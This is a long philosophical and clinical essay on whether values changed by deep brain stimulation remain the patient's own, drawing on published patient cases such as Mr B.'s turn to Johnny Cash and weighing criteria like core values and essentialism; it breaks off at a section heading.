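# When changed values are still one's own: criteria from brain stimulation, cognitive augmentation and idealized selves

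## The question and the concepts it needs

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in a chosen region of the brain and a battery-powered device sends adjustable current through them. It is best known as a treatment for Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder of movement, where it can reduce a tremor that drugs no longer control. Some patients also start to want things they did not want before, or stop caring about things they used to care about. Pugh (2020) recounts in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that three papers in the early 2000s included remarks from patients such as "I do not feel like myself anymore". Ethicists have argued ever since about when values changed in this way are still the person's own.

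The argument matters in practice because DBS goes on for years and doctors need the patient's consent more than once. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, imagine a woman with anorexia who agrees to the treatment. While the current is on, she embraces her new desires and asks for more stimulation in future. When it is off, she is horrified at what she became and withdraws her consent. Her doctors then have two sincere but opposite instructions from her.

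When a brain intervention changes what a person wants, someone (the patient, a doctor, a relative, perhaps a court) has to decide whether the new wants count as that person's own. A change is identity-preserving if, by some stated criterion, the resulting values are still the original person's own, and the dispute is over which criterion to use.

### How the treatment works

A typical electrode contact is 1.27 mm across and 1.5 mm high. Wires connect the electrodes to a pulse generator, usually in the chest, that works much like a pacemaker. Over several visits, a clinician chooses which contacts to use and sets the strength, width and frequency of the pulses. *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity* (2025) gives the common ranges as 1 to 3.5 volts, pulse widths of 60 to 210 microseconds and 130 to 185 pulses a second. Patients can switch the device off and surgeons can remove the whole system,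 whereas the older operations, which destroyed tissue, could not be undone. Newer "adaptive" systems, now on the market for Parkinson's disease, measure the brain's electrical rhythms and adjust the current automatically, so it can change without anyone deciding at that moment that it should.

Fleeting, Gunduz and colleagues (2026), in *Deep brain stimulation think tank*, put the number of deep brain stimulation (DBS) devices implanted worldwide at about 300,000. Regulators have cleared DBS for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions), drug-resistant epilepsy, and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Its use for depression and Alzheimer's disease remains experimental, according to Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

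Current meant to treat a tremor may also affect what a person wants if it spreads slightly beyond the brain's motor loop and reaches neighboring loops. These loops are circuits that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, to the thalamus and back to the cortex. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, describe a motor loop that runs parallel to a cognitive loop, which serves planning and the control of emotion, and to two limbic loops, one tied to emotion and the other to inhibition.

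The current does not have to spread far to reach tissue outside its target. The usual target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus, a lens-shaped structure with a volume of 50 to 80 cubic millimeters on most scans, though Prasad and Wallén-Mackenzie (2024), in *Architecture of the subthalamic nucleus*, note that some methods give about twice that. *Machine learning-based optimization of dual subthalamic nucleus and substantia nigra targeting* (2026) models the tissue that one milliampere activates as a sphere of 2 mm radius. Its volume is about 34 cubic millimeters, roughly two fifths to two thirds of the nucleus on the smaller estimates. Surgeons also do not place electrodes exactly where they aim. In a comparison that Fleeting and colleagues summarize, the average miss was 1.4 mm with a surgical robot and 1.9 mm with a conventional frame.

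The standard picture divides the nucleus into a motor zone on its upper outer side, an associative zone that serves cognition, and a limbic zone towards the inner side. If the current stays in the motor zone, it should not affect mood. But the zones overlap and blend into one another, and there may be no border between them. Prasad and Wallén-Mackenzie cite a survey of primate studies in which anatomists counted anywhere from zero to four subdivisions.

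The clinical record still fits this rough layout. Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, reviewed 16 studies and found links between stimulation of the inner part of the nucleus and episodes of hypomania, an elevated and driven mood short of full mania. They also linked voltages above 3 volts to temporary psychiatric symptoms. Reprogramming the stimulator often helps. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) cites a patient whose acute hypomania cleared when clinicians cut the frequency from 130 to 5 pulses a second. Prasad and Wallén-Mackenzie observe that the part of the nucleus most closely linked to hypomania is also the part surgeons target when they treat OCD. In psychiatric uses, the main purpose of the operation may be to change what the patient feels and wants.

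Brain stimulation is only one possible cause when a patient changes. Parkinson's disease itself brings depression and apathy. The dopamine drugs that treat it can trigger gambling or hypersexuality, and reducing them, as doctors usually do after successful surgery, can cause apathy. Wilt and colleagues consider these influences hard to separate. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) describes changes in personality or sense of identity as unusual, and typically mild and transient, so the cases that trouble ethicists are exceptions.

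### Values, traits, urges and preferences

Everyday talk about what a person "wants" covers several things that an intervention might alter separately. Suppose a teacher, at the end of a long afternoon, feels a pull to shout at a boy who will not sit down. This passing pull is an urge. She is also irritable on good days as well as bad ones, and this stable tendency is a trait. She would choose to teach in the morning rather than the afternoon, and ranking one option above another in this way is a preference. Finally, she thinks it good that children should not be afraid of her and takes this as a reason not to shout, which makes it one of her values. This value counts against her urge and her trait, and it explains her preference, since she is calmer before noon.

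If a pill made her placid, she would lose a trait she never liked and keep her values. If it instead left her temper alone but made her stop caring whether the children were afraid, her colleagues might notice less at first, yet the change would seem deeper.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, define valuing more precisely. On their account, a person values something when she believes it is good, in the sense that she thinks she has reasons to pursue it, so liking it is not enough. They had already argued in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* that a patient who keeps stimulating a region involved in reward may be strongly motivated to continue without valuing what she gets.

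The distinction matters for consent. A man whose stimulator gives him sexual urges he deplores can still weigh them against the relief of his other symptoms and decide whether to continue. If the stimulator has changed what he values, he makes that decision using the changed values, so his choice to continue is weaker evidence that he should.

Losing a value is sometimes hard to distinguish from losing the drive to act on it. Pugh and colleagues' example of damage to values is apathy, which they describe as a failure to be moved to express or act on them. But a man with apathy might still believe that his friendships are good and that he has every reason to keep them up, yet feel no motivation to call his friends. By Pugh and colleagues' own definition, he still values them. Whether he has lost the value itself depends on how much motivation one takes valuing to require.

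Psychologists often sort personality into layers, with traits at the base, then goals and values, then the story a person tells of her life. Wilt and colleagues found that studies using standardized scales on DBS patients dealt almost exclusively with traits. These studies therefore offer limited evidence about whether changed values are still a person's own, because they rarely measured values.

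### Which sense of "the same person"

"She is not the same person" can mean that her character has changed or that she is literally a different individual. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom *Withering Minds* quotes, illustrated the distinction with a billiard ball. A white ball painted red has changed, but it is still the same ball. Philosophers say it has kept its numerical identity, meaning that it is one and the same individual at both times. When people say that a man has not been the same since his accident, they mean that his character has changed and take his numerical identity for granted.

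Marya Schechtman, another philosopher, gave the DBS debate the terms it now uses. Her re-identification question is what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another. Her characterization question is which of the many things a person believes, wants and cares about define who she is. Schechtman answers the second with an account of narrative identity, on which who someone is depends on the life story that connects her past, present and expected future. That story must be explicable and true to the facts. Some such constraint seems necessary, because people may define themselves as something they have never been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of someone convinced that he is Napoleon.

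The characterization question is nearly always the one at stake in DBS. If a person is a living human animal, as biological theories hold, she remains the same one for as long as the animal lives, however much her tastes change. Psychological theories, such as Parfit's account in terms of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and desire, could in principle imply otherwise, but Pugh thinks it highly unlikely that DBS breaks enough of these connections. Patients' own complaints also suggest that the same person remains. A woman who says that the stimulator has taken away her old warmth is reporting a loss, and she can have lost that warmth only if she is the person who used to have it.

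If numerical identity did fail, the earlier person would have ceased to exist, the later one could not fairly be held responsible for her predecessor's crimes, and any instructions the earlier person had signed about future treatment would be someone else's. A change in narrative identity has none of these consequences. The patient remains the same person, with the same debts and promises, though there is a real question about which of her desires to heed. Some critics have nonetheless attacked the whole debate as dubious metaphysics that endangers patients. Nyholm (2017), in *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?*, replies that these critics misunderstand what much of the debate is about.

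Patients' answers do not always reveal which sense they have in mind. Peter Zuk reports in Policywise's *Can deep brain stimulation make you a 'different person'?* that when researchers asked people with OCD whether DBS had changed them as persons, some in effect said no, because they had become more themselves, and others said yes, for the same reason. Both groups were trying to describe authenticity, which means living by what is truly one's own. Philosophers disagree over whether people discover what is truly their own or make it so by choosing, and Pugh and colleagues hold that authenticity involves both.

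### Treatment, augmentation and idealization

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment that aims to bring an ill person nearer to health. Cognitive augmentation would raise memory, reasoning or other mental abilities above a person's healthy level. Idealization is a thought experiment and changes nobody. One asks what a person would want if she had better information, reasoned better or reflected longer, and takes the answer as a guide to what she ought to want or what she fundamentally wants. This imagined version of her, treated as an adviser, is her idealized self. In all three cases, someone with changed wants claims to speak for the person who had the old ones.

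The first two categories may soon overlap. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Costin, Brehar and colleagues, 2025) describes a therapy that has moved beyond treating Parkinson's patients and has the potential for "enhancement-focused" uses.

Patients who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS) are the best available evidence for the cases of cognitive augmentation and idealized selves, mostly because there are actual patients to study. Nobody can interview an idealized self, and surgeons do not implant electrodes in healthy people to see how greater intelligence affects their loyalties. A DBS patient has a known date of surgery, and her stimulation can be adjusted or turned off. Researchers can question her and her husband before and after the operation, and with the stimulation on and off.

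It is unclear how far lessons from deep brain stimulation (DBS) apply to cognitive augmentation, partly because DBS patients start out ill. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people with Parkinson's disease reported that DBS had restored characteristics they valued in themselves. A healthy person who takes up an augmentation has no such earlier self to recover, so she cannot defend the change by saying that it restored who she was.

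Another obstacle is biological. The effect of stimulation may reverse depending on the state of the brain, which would make results from sick brains a poor guide to healthy ones. The same proceedings describe work by Michael Fox's team on 107 patients in three groups, with either Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. Electrodes connected to one memory circuit were associated with cognitive decline in patients under 65 and with improvement in older ones, whichever disease they had. Preliminary results for depression look similar. Stimulation connected to the depression circuit helped people who were severely depressed beforehand, but was followed by depression in people who had not been depressed.

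The changes also differ in kind. DBS can shift mood, drive and impulse, while general cognition mostly holds steady, apart from a common decline in verbal fluency that Pomes and colleagues report. Augmentation would improve the faculties with which a person examines her values, and idealization improves them by stipulation. DBS therefore raises the question of whether a mood has distorted someone's judgment, while augmentation and idealization raise the question of whether her better judgment may overrule her old one. They also have no obvious counterpart to the DBS off switch, since a person who has come to understand something cannot easily go back to not understanding it.

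Even for brain stimulation, the evidence is thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed ten years of the ethical literature and included 77 publications. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and two contained quantitative data.

### The competing criteria

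Pugh divides the proposed tests into those based on the content of a change (what changed) and those based on its process (how it came about). Some proposals use both.

On the core-values view, a change preserves identity if it leaves intact the attitudes on which many of a person's other attitudes depend. On the narrative view, she must be able to fit the change into a truthful and intelligible story of her life. On the endorsement and coherence view, she must approve of the new value on reflection, and it must make sense given the values she already held. A fourth group holds that a change preserves identity if she directed it herself, even if it took her far from where she began. Others hold that identity is the wrong test, and that doctors should instead ask whether the change is good for the patient and whether she can still make her own decisions.

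## Patients whose wants and character changed

Ethicists have argued about changed values largely through the cases of a few patients. The details matter because a criterion that works well for one patient may work badly for another. Clinicians observed some of the changes, patients described others, and relatives and friends had their own views. Occasionally a patient changed back after someone altered the stimulation current or a battery failed.

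### The man who took to Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a married man of 59 who had had OCD for 46 years. He dreaded uncertainty and anything illogical, hoarded things and constantly sought reassurance, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped him much. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that helps to process reward. Within six months his score on the standard scale for OCD fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild), and his anxiety and depression almost disappeared. Stimulation may not explain all of the improvement, since his doctors added behavioral therapy once the first symptoms had eased. He said that he felt confident, calm and assertive, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II", the new and improved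 version.

He had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, whom he liked best. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, preferred the recordings from the seventies and eighties, when Cash's voice was fuller, and walked up and down the room to them feeling like the hero of a film. He still enjoyed the music after years of repetition. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were accidentally turned off, he ignored Cash without noticing and went back to his old favorites.

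Mr B.'s taste switched back when the batteries ran flat, which is good evidence that the new taste depended on the current, though it does not show how. Mantione and colleagues asked whether he had simply replaced his old compulsions with a new one. They rejected the idea because he listened for pleasure, felt no anxiety beforehand and suffered no discomfort if someone stopped him. They also considered whether he had become a confident man and liked music that suited a confident man. He remarked that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS". The battery failures do not show whether stimulation changed his taste directly or through his confidence, since losing the current would probably have reduced his confidence as well as any direct effect on musical pleasure. The interruptions were also unplanned, and Mantione and colleagues do not record how many there were.

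Mr B.'s liking for a singer is a preference, and on its own is little evidence of what he thinks good. His behaviour towards other people changed more, and a second record of him describes that change. He appears as "Adrian" in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), for which de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people treated for OCD with stimulation of the nucleus accumbens.

Adrian recalled that a few minutes after the stimulation began, someone asked him whether he had noticed that he was completely different. He hadn't noticed until he thought about it, and then he agreed. Mantione and colleagues describe his symptoms easing over the first six weeks. Both accounts could be right if his manner changed before his symptoms did, though his memory of such a dramatic moment may not be accurate. He called his self before the operation "Adrian-1" and his self after it "Adrian-2". After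 the operation he was more open and spontaneous, and glad to be able to join his wife at birthday parties and dinners.

Adrian also believed that he had become more himself, the man he would have been if he had not fallen ill at 13. Part of his evidence was that he now caught himself doing things his father used to do, which made him think they were "in the genes". This was a guess, because he had no healthy adulthood to compare himself with. He acknowledged this, saying that from the first weeks of the illness he had arranged his habits and chosen the people around him to cope with it, and that without it he would have been "a totally different person".

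His wife was pleased that he suffered less, but she felt that "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in the street and in shops, did not notice when he annoyed people, and lectured friends on the latest DBS research without asking much about their own lives. She was often embarrassed and went out with him less. Her testimony has a similar limit to his, because he had had OCD since boyhood and she formed her sense of who he really was while the illness dominated his life.

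The couple tried other settings, but the compulsions came back at once, so in Adrian's case nobody found a way to keep the relief and lose the tactlessness. This is evidence about the stimulator and its target. It doesn't favor either spouse's account of which Adrian was the real one, because he would be expected to change back under both.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, described a Dutch man of 62 with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent. A mood stabilizer did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and his judgment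 returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. They could find no setting at which he was both mentally competent and mobile.

The patient's remaining options were a nursing home, where he would be lucid but bedridden without stimulation, or a chronic psychiatric ward, where stimulation would leave him manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was off. In that state, he chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished. There is a separate dispute over whether such a choice is still binding once the patient is manic.

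The dilemma developed gradually. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a later Dutch paper on the ethics of psychiatric DBS, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain that as the disease progressed, the gap narrowed between a setting too low to help his movement and one high enough to disinhibit him, until only the two extremes remained. He seems to have had a workable setting for a while and lost it as the disease worsened. Retellings tend to leave out this gradual change. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D’Sa (2025) write of a decline "upon the activation of the stimulator", as if he had lost his competence as soon as it was switched on.

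Leentjens and his later co-authors report the patient's choice but not his reasons or what his family thought of it. Philosophers have suggested reasons for him. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon assumes that mania was a lesser evil for him than losing control of his body. On this reading, the satisfaction of moving again outweighed any wider commitments he might have pursued with a clear head. Glannon compares him with Freud, who had a painful cancer of the mouth for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end of his life, because he would rather think in torment than lose the ability to think clearly.

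The philosopher Kraemer argues that the choice was less about autonomy than authenticity. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, considers this kind of disagreement somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient. The objection applies about as well to Glannon's reading. A man might choose mobility because he felt more himself on his feet or because he could not bear to lie still, and the choice would look the same to an observer.

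Still, unlike the people in the other cases, this man knew when he was lucid what stimulation did to him and asked for it anyway, whereas the imagined woman with anorexia recoiled from her stimulated self. He approved of being stimulated, but that doesn't mean he approved of the wants he would have while stimulated. He may well have thought his manic spending sprees foolish and accepted them so that he could walk.

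Turning a stimulator down also does not cleanly return the brain to its earlier state. Meier and D'Sa note that the effects can take up to a few hours to wear off, that scarring around the electrodes is probably permanent, and that there may be small lasting changes in the surrounding tissue. Sometimes the mental effect also outlasts the current. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease whose mania continued after stimulation stopped. If a change disappears with the current, the current was probably sustaining it, but the current may also have started a change that remains.

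### Janet and participant 17

Most of the patients whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed thought, like Adrian, that they had become more themselves. Two women gave more troubled accounts. Neither is a typical patient. The researchers chose people for the variety of their experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who had unusual stories or told them well. The interviews took place 6 to 91 months after surgery, so the patients described their earlier selves from memory.

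A woman de Haan and colleagues call Janet lost a large part of her OCD symptoms and was very happy about it, but she also lost things she had liked. She could no longer concentrate enough to read a magazine, and she felt that her creativity as a painter had gone. She now stood up for herself and told people bluntly what she thought, and she lost friends over it. She was also less interested in other people, which bothered her a lot. She used to rush to help, but now she waited to see whether somebody else would.

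When Janet was asked whether the change made her more or less like herself, she first wondered, "is this still me?" A little later she said she thought she was "more like I am now", but was not used to it yet. She explained that OCD had made her adapt to others, and that the accommodating woman her friends remembered was partly a product of the illness. She said her friends felt that she was not Janet anymore, and she thought her mother, who had died shortly before the operation, would have found her very much changed. Janet is the only source for these outside opinions.

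She said that keeping a friendship used to matter more to her than how she felt about what a friend had said, but that it no longer did. If she ended up with no friends, she said, there was nothing she could do about it. This suggests that more than her manners had changed, including her priorities and perhaps her values. De Haan and colleagues describe no attempt to reverse the change with other settings, so it is unclear whether her old concern for people would return, or whether the stimulation had removed it. They point out that any large drop in anxiety, however doctors achieve it, might bring many of the changes their patients described. A woman who has placated people for years out of fear could stop simply because she is less afraid.

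Janet and Adrian both claim their new character as their own, though he enjoys his and she dislikes much of hers. If a change were a patient's own only when she approved of it, Janet's bluntness would not be hers, yet she thinks it is. She may be wrong, since "This is who I really was all along" is also a consoling thing to believe about an effect one cannot get rid of.

Participant 17 in de Haan and colleagues' study had no such doubts about one of her changes. After the operation she wanted sex all the time, when once every two weeks would have been fine. The desire was strong and directed at her partner, but she did not recognize it as hers. She felt "as if there was someone standing next to me who has this". She told her DBS therapist, and they found a better setting. The desire subsided, and she said, "Now it's me again."

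Hers is the clearest reversal in the study. She rejected her heightened sexual desire while she still had it, so her judgment did not depend on first returning to her earlier state, and she felt the same way after the adjustment. Her partner was present at the interview but took no part, which may have affected how she talked about the desire. Nobody compared the two settings without her knowing which was which. Some other patients experience the same side effect as a return to their normal sexuality.

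Even with the new setting, Participant 17 was short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. She was also the only one of the 18 who felt that treatment had made her less herself overall. At first she put these problems down to her personality, until a therapist who had known her since she was 15 told her that it "did not really belong to you before". But she had also been short-tempered during her depression, and she was taking part in therapy again, so the stimulator is only one possible cause.

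### Alienation caused and alienation ended

Kraemer drew the contrast between such patients before these interviews appeared. *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) re-examines a study in which Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. Schüpbach's team studied how well the patients adjusted to work and family life, and described several as having failed to adjust. Kraemer argues that this misses what the patients were talking about, which was whether they felt like themselves. She calls that feeling "authenticity" and its opposite "alienation". This is a weaker notion than authenticity itself, because a person can feel like herself and be mistaken, and Kraemer allows that other people may sometimes reasonably correct such a mistake.

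Kraemer's example of alienation after treatment is a 38-year-old journalist who had had Parkinson's disease for 30 years. Before the operation she said that fighting the disease gave meaning to her life, and she hoped that stimulation would let her get on with her projects. Her movement improved by 75 percent and she stopped taking her Parkinson's drugs. Eighteen months later she had stopped working and lost interest in her family, and she said, "Now I feel like a machine, I've lost my passion." Kraemer thinks that she had identified with the struggle and lost her purpose when it ended. Twelve of the 29 patients had been motivated by fighting the disease and felt lost after surgery.

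A more ordinary explanation is that coming off her dopamine drugs had left her apathetic. Schüpbach's team found no depression in her, but they reported that in some patients the sense of being a stranger to oneself went with marked apathy. Kraemer's reading and the medical one are compatible, since a person might feel that she has lost herself because she can no longer care about anything. But they have different implications for treatment, because a doctor can adjust the drugs if the apathy comes from missing dopamine but can't prescribe a replacement for the enemy she lost. The case history as Kraemer quotes it doesn't show what would have happened with the stimulator off or the drugs restored.

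A 48-year-old accountant had the opposite experience. For seven years he had worked half-time while his wife ran the household, managed the money and helped him hide his illness. After the operation he wanted new friends and his old standing back. "During all these years of illness, I was asleep," he said. His wife became depressed and said that she would rather have him as he was before, "always nice and docile". Kraemer thinks stimulation ended his alienation, and concludes from his case and the journalist's that health and feeling like oneself need not go together.

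The accountant's wife and Adrian's wife both reject their changed husbands, but their complaints carry different weight. Adrian's wife describes behavior that he failed to notice but that friends and strangers could also observe. The accountant's wife mostly describes the loss of her own role. The accountant also had a healthy adult life before the disease, which makes his claim to have recovered himself easier to check than Adrian's.

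Kraemer's third case is harder to classify. A 45-year-old business executive had hidden her disease from her colleagues and lived for her work. After surgery she had no trace of her movement problems, but she kept putting off her return to the office, shopped on the internet, threatened her husband with divorce, joined patients' associations and wanted people to recognize her as sick. Kraemer reads this as emancipation, in which an overburdened woman at last stops pretending. That reading may be right, but the woman also became severely depressed after the operation and complained that she could not concentrate, and in the remarks Kraemer quotes she never says that she felt more herself. Kraemer largely infers that the change was authentic, and she warns that her study is too small to support general conclusions.

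Some philosophers object that when patients call a state of mind "authentic", they just mean that it is pleasant. Kraemer replies that feeling like oneself need not be pleasant. Janet's case shows this, but Kraemer's own three cases do little to show it, since the accountant is happy and the journalist is miserable.

It is unclear why the same treatment alienates one person and restores another. Pugh reports a suggestion by Gilbert and colleagues that it depends partly on how patients saw themselves in relation to their illness before surgery. They distinguish "deteriorative" estrangement, in which a patient feels powerless and diminished, from "restorative" estrangement, in which she feels she has regained something central to her from before the disease. Their suggestion fits the journalist's case well, since she had been ill from the age of eight and had built her life around resisting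 her illness.

Thinking of oneself as a machine does not distress every patient the way it distressed her. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a study of patients and their family caregivers, one man cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. Patients may also regain their old selves without becoming who they want to be. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* followed six patients and five caregivers from before the operation to nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness, but still far from their ideal selves.

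A woman with epilepsy quoted in *Embodiment and Estrangement* used even stronger language, saying "with this device I found myself". Her implant forecast seizures rather than stimulating her brain, and its warnings let her make decisions without worrying about what might happen. Another patient in the same trial had the opposite experience. Since patients can feel profoundly changed, for better or worse, by a device that doesn't stimulate the brain, a patient's sense of having become someone else is weak evidence that stimulation has directly altered what she wants.

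Helmut Dubiel, a German professor diagnosed with Parkinson's disease at 46, wrote about his brain stimulator in his memoir, *Deep within the Brain* (Dubiel, 2006). He says that the device gives him energy and mobility, and that he became reconciled to it once he began to turn it off more often. With the current off, he can think and talk "just like before", but only for two hours. He describes a trade-off between moving and speaking, and doesn't describe the stimulated man as a stranger. The Dutch patient settled on one side of a similar trade-off, whereas Dubiel goes back and forth.

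## Preserving a person's core values

Mr B. came to love Johnny Cash's music, and Janet came to care less about keeping her friends. Most people would say that Janet changed more deeply. The obvious explanation is that she lost something central to who she was, while only his taste in music changed. One natural test is whether a person still cares about what she cared about most before the operation. If she does, her new wants count as her own.

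This test is practical partly because a patient can tell her doctors what matters most to her before stimulation begins, which gives them a record that the stimulation cannot have altered. It also doesn't require anyone to determine whether the stimulation, the drugs or simple recovery caused the change, which is often impossible. And it allows for large changes in mood, energy, taste and manners. But the best argument for the test is that it explains why the patient has the authority to judge her new wants. If she still holds the values she used to judge by, her earlier self would have had reason to respect her verdict.

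### Counting psychological connections

The broadest version of the idea counts every psychological connection that survives. Parfit's theory of numerical identity starts from direct connections, such as remembering yesterday's walk, phoning a son because one intended to last night, or still holding a belief or desire from the day before. Connectedness is a matter of degree, and Parfit, as quoted by Pugh, calls it strong when the number of connections over a day is "at least half the number that hold over every day" in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 70 may share few memories or desires with the girl she was at 10 and still be continuous with her, because each day in between connects strongly to the next. Parfit holds that such continuity is necessary for a person to persist, but not sufficient.

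Suppose that 10,000 psychological connections normally hold from one day to the next. An operation would have to sever more than 5,000 of them to break continuity. If a patient's stimulator dampens her interest in her work, gives her new sexual desires and disrupts 300 of her beliefs, wants and intentions overnight, she keeps 9,700 connections, so continuity holds. She still knows where she lives, remembers her wedding and intends to see the dentist on Thursday. Pugh gives severe Alzheimer's disease as an example of a condition that might break continuity.

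So nearly every DBS patient passes Parfit's test, including those who seem like a different person to their families. The test is too coarse for changed values because it counts every psychological connection equally. A man who stops loving his daughter loses one desire, or perhaps a few dozen, and he might lose as many connections by forgetting an afternoon. A finer test has to give some connections more weight than others.

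### Load-bearing attitudes

Witt, Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Brain Stimulation and the Search for Identity*, propose such a weighting. They set numerical identity aside and ask which attitudes make someone the person she is. They reject some theorists' view that every mental and bodily state is part of the self, because a person would then change identity whenever she scratched her head. Instead, they divide attitudes into a core and a periphery, and define the core by what depends on it. They compare core attitudes to the load-bearing walls of a house, because removing one makes the house collapse, while removing a partition does not.

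Witt and colleagues compare a belief about the weather with a belief in God. Someone who thought it was windy and finds that it isn't has little else to revise, whereas someone who firmly believed in God and stops believing has to revise countless other beliefs. They call this "a profound paradigm shift", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Less central attitudes depend on core ones, but not the reverse. In their example, Sheila wants to buy her grandmother roses because she cares about her. When Sheila learns that her grandmother dislikes flowers, she drops the plan but cares about her as much as before. The example also shows why coherence alone cannot identify the core, since the wish to buy roses fitted well with what Sheila cared about most.

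A small invented case shows how the model works. Ruth drives a bus, and seven of her attitudes depend on one another as follows.

| Ruth's attitude | What it rests on | How many others fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother's children should have a good start in life | Nothing else | 5 |
| She should save for their schooling | The children's good start | 3 |
| She should drive the night route, which pays more | Saving | 1 |
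| She should buy thick curtains so that she can sleep by day | The night route | 0 |
| She should buy the cheapest coffee | Saving | 0 |
| She should visit the children on Sundays | The children's good start | 0 |
| Brass bands are worth hearing | Nothing else | 0 |

If Ruth starts buying expensive coffee after an operation, nothing else has to change. If she stops caring what happens to the children, she no longer has a reason to visit or to save, and without a reason to save she has no reason to work nights or buy curtains. She loses six of her seven attitudes, keeping only the one about brass bands, but on Parfit's count she has lost six connections out of thousands.

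Ruth's saving is harder to classify, because it rests on something else while three other attitudes rest on it. Witt and colleagues leave open whether such an attitude can belong to the core, and they concede that they do not yet have a criterion for core attitudes. De Haan and colleagues ask how many beliefs and desires have to change along with an attitude before it counts as foundational. A defender can reply that it is often enough to rank attitudes by how central they are. A doctor choosing between a setting that makes Ruth careless about coffee and one that makes her careless about the children does not need a threshold. But Adrian and his wife had only one setting that worked, and they could not have used a ranking to decide whether the change it caused was too deep to accept.

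The number of dependents is also an imperfect guide to how much something matters. Suppose Ruth grieves for her dead sister, and none of her plans depend on that grief. Under the model, her grief is peripheral. Perhaps it shapes her in ways the table leaves out, but to include them, whoever draws up the table must already know what is important to her.

The model is more useful for distinguishing the loss of a core value from a general loss of drive. If Ruth stopped caring about the children, she would still enjoy brass bands, whereas apathy would probably spoil those too. Witt and colleagues' puzzle case is the journalist who said she felt like a machine. It is hard to believe that her interest in her work, her family and life in general all depended on her fight against Parkinson's disease, so the breadth of her loss fits apathy better than the loss of a single core value.

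The trait questionnaires that researchers usually give DBS patients are unlikely to settle such cases, because they don't measure how a person's attitudes depend on one another. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend adding interviews with patients and caregivers before and after surgery. Pugh cites a study of 27 Parkinson's patients in which interviews revealed important changes that the standard scales had missed.

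### The true self as something to discover

Essentialists, whose view is older and more popular, also judge a change by its content. They believe that each person has a true self made up of fixed, biologically based characteristics, and that she lives authentically when she discovers these characteristics and acts on them. They count a new desire as hers if it fits that self.

The essentialist view resembles the core-periphery model, but the two can disagree about the same patient. Witt and colleagues allow that upbringing, manipulation or an electrode might give someone her core attitudes, and that she can lose them. An essentialist thinks that illness can hide the true self but not replace it. Adrian had arranged his life around OCD since he was 13. If most of his other attitudes depended on his dread of uncertainty, treatment changed his core on Witt and colleagues' model. An essentialist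 can say that it revealed his true self. Pugh points out that even a drastic change can be authentic on the essentialist view if the person had not been living in accordance with her true self before.

It is difficult to find out what a person's true self contains. Many philosophers doubt that anyone has a self so fixed, and Adrian's evidence for his own was that he had picked up his father's habits. Pugh notes that people with mental disorders often use the idea of a true self to guide their choices. That hardly shows the idea is true, but it does give doctors a reason to understand it.

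### What people treat as essential

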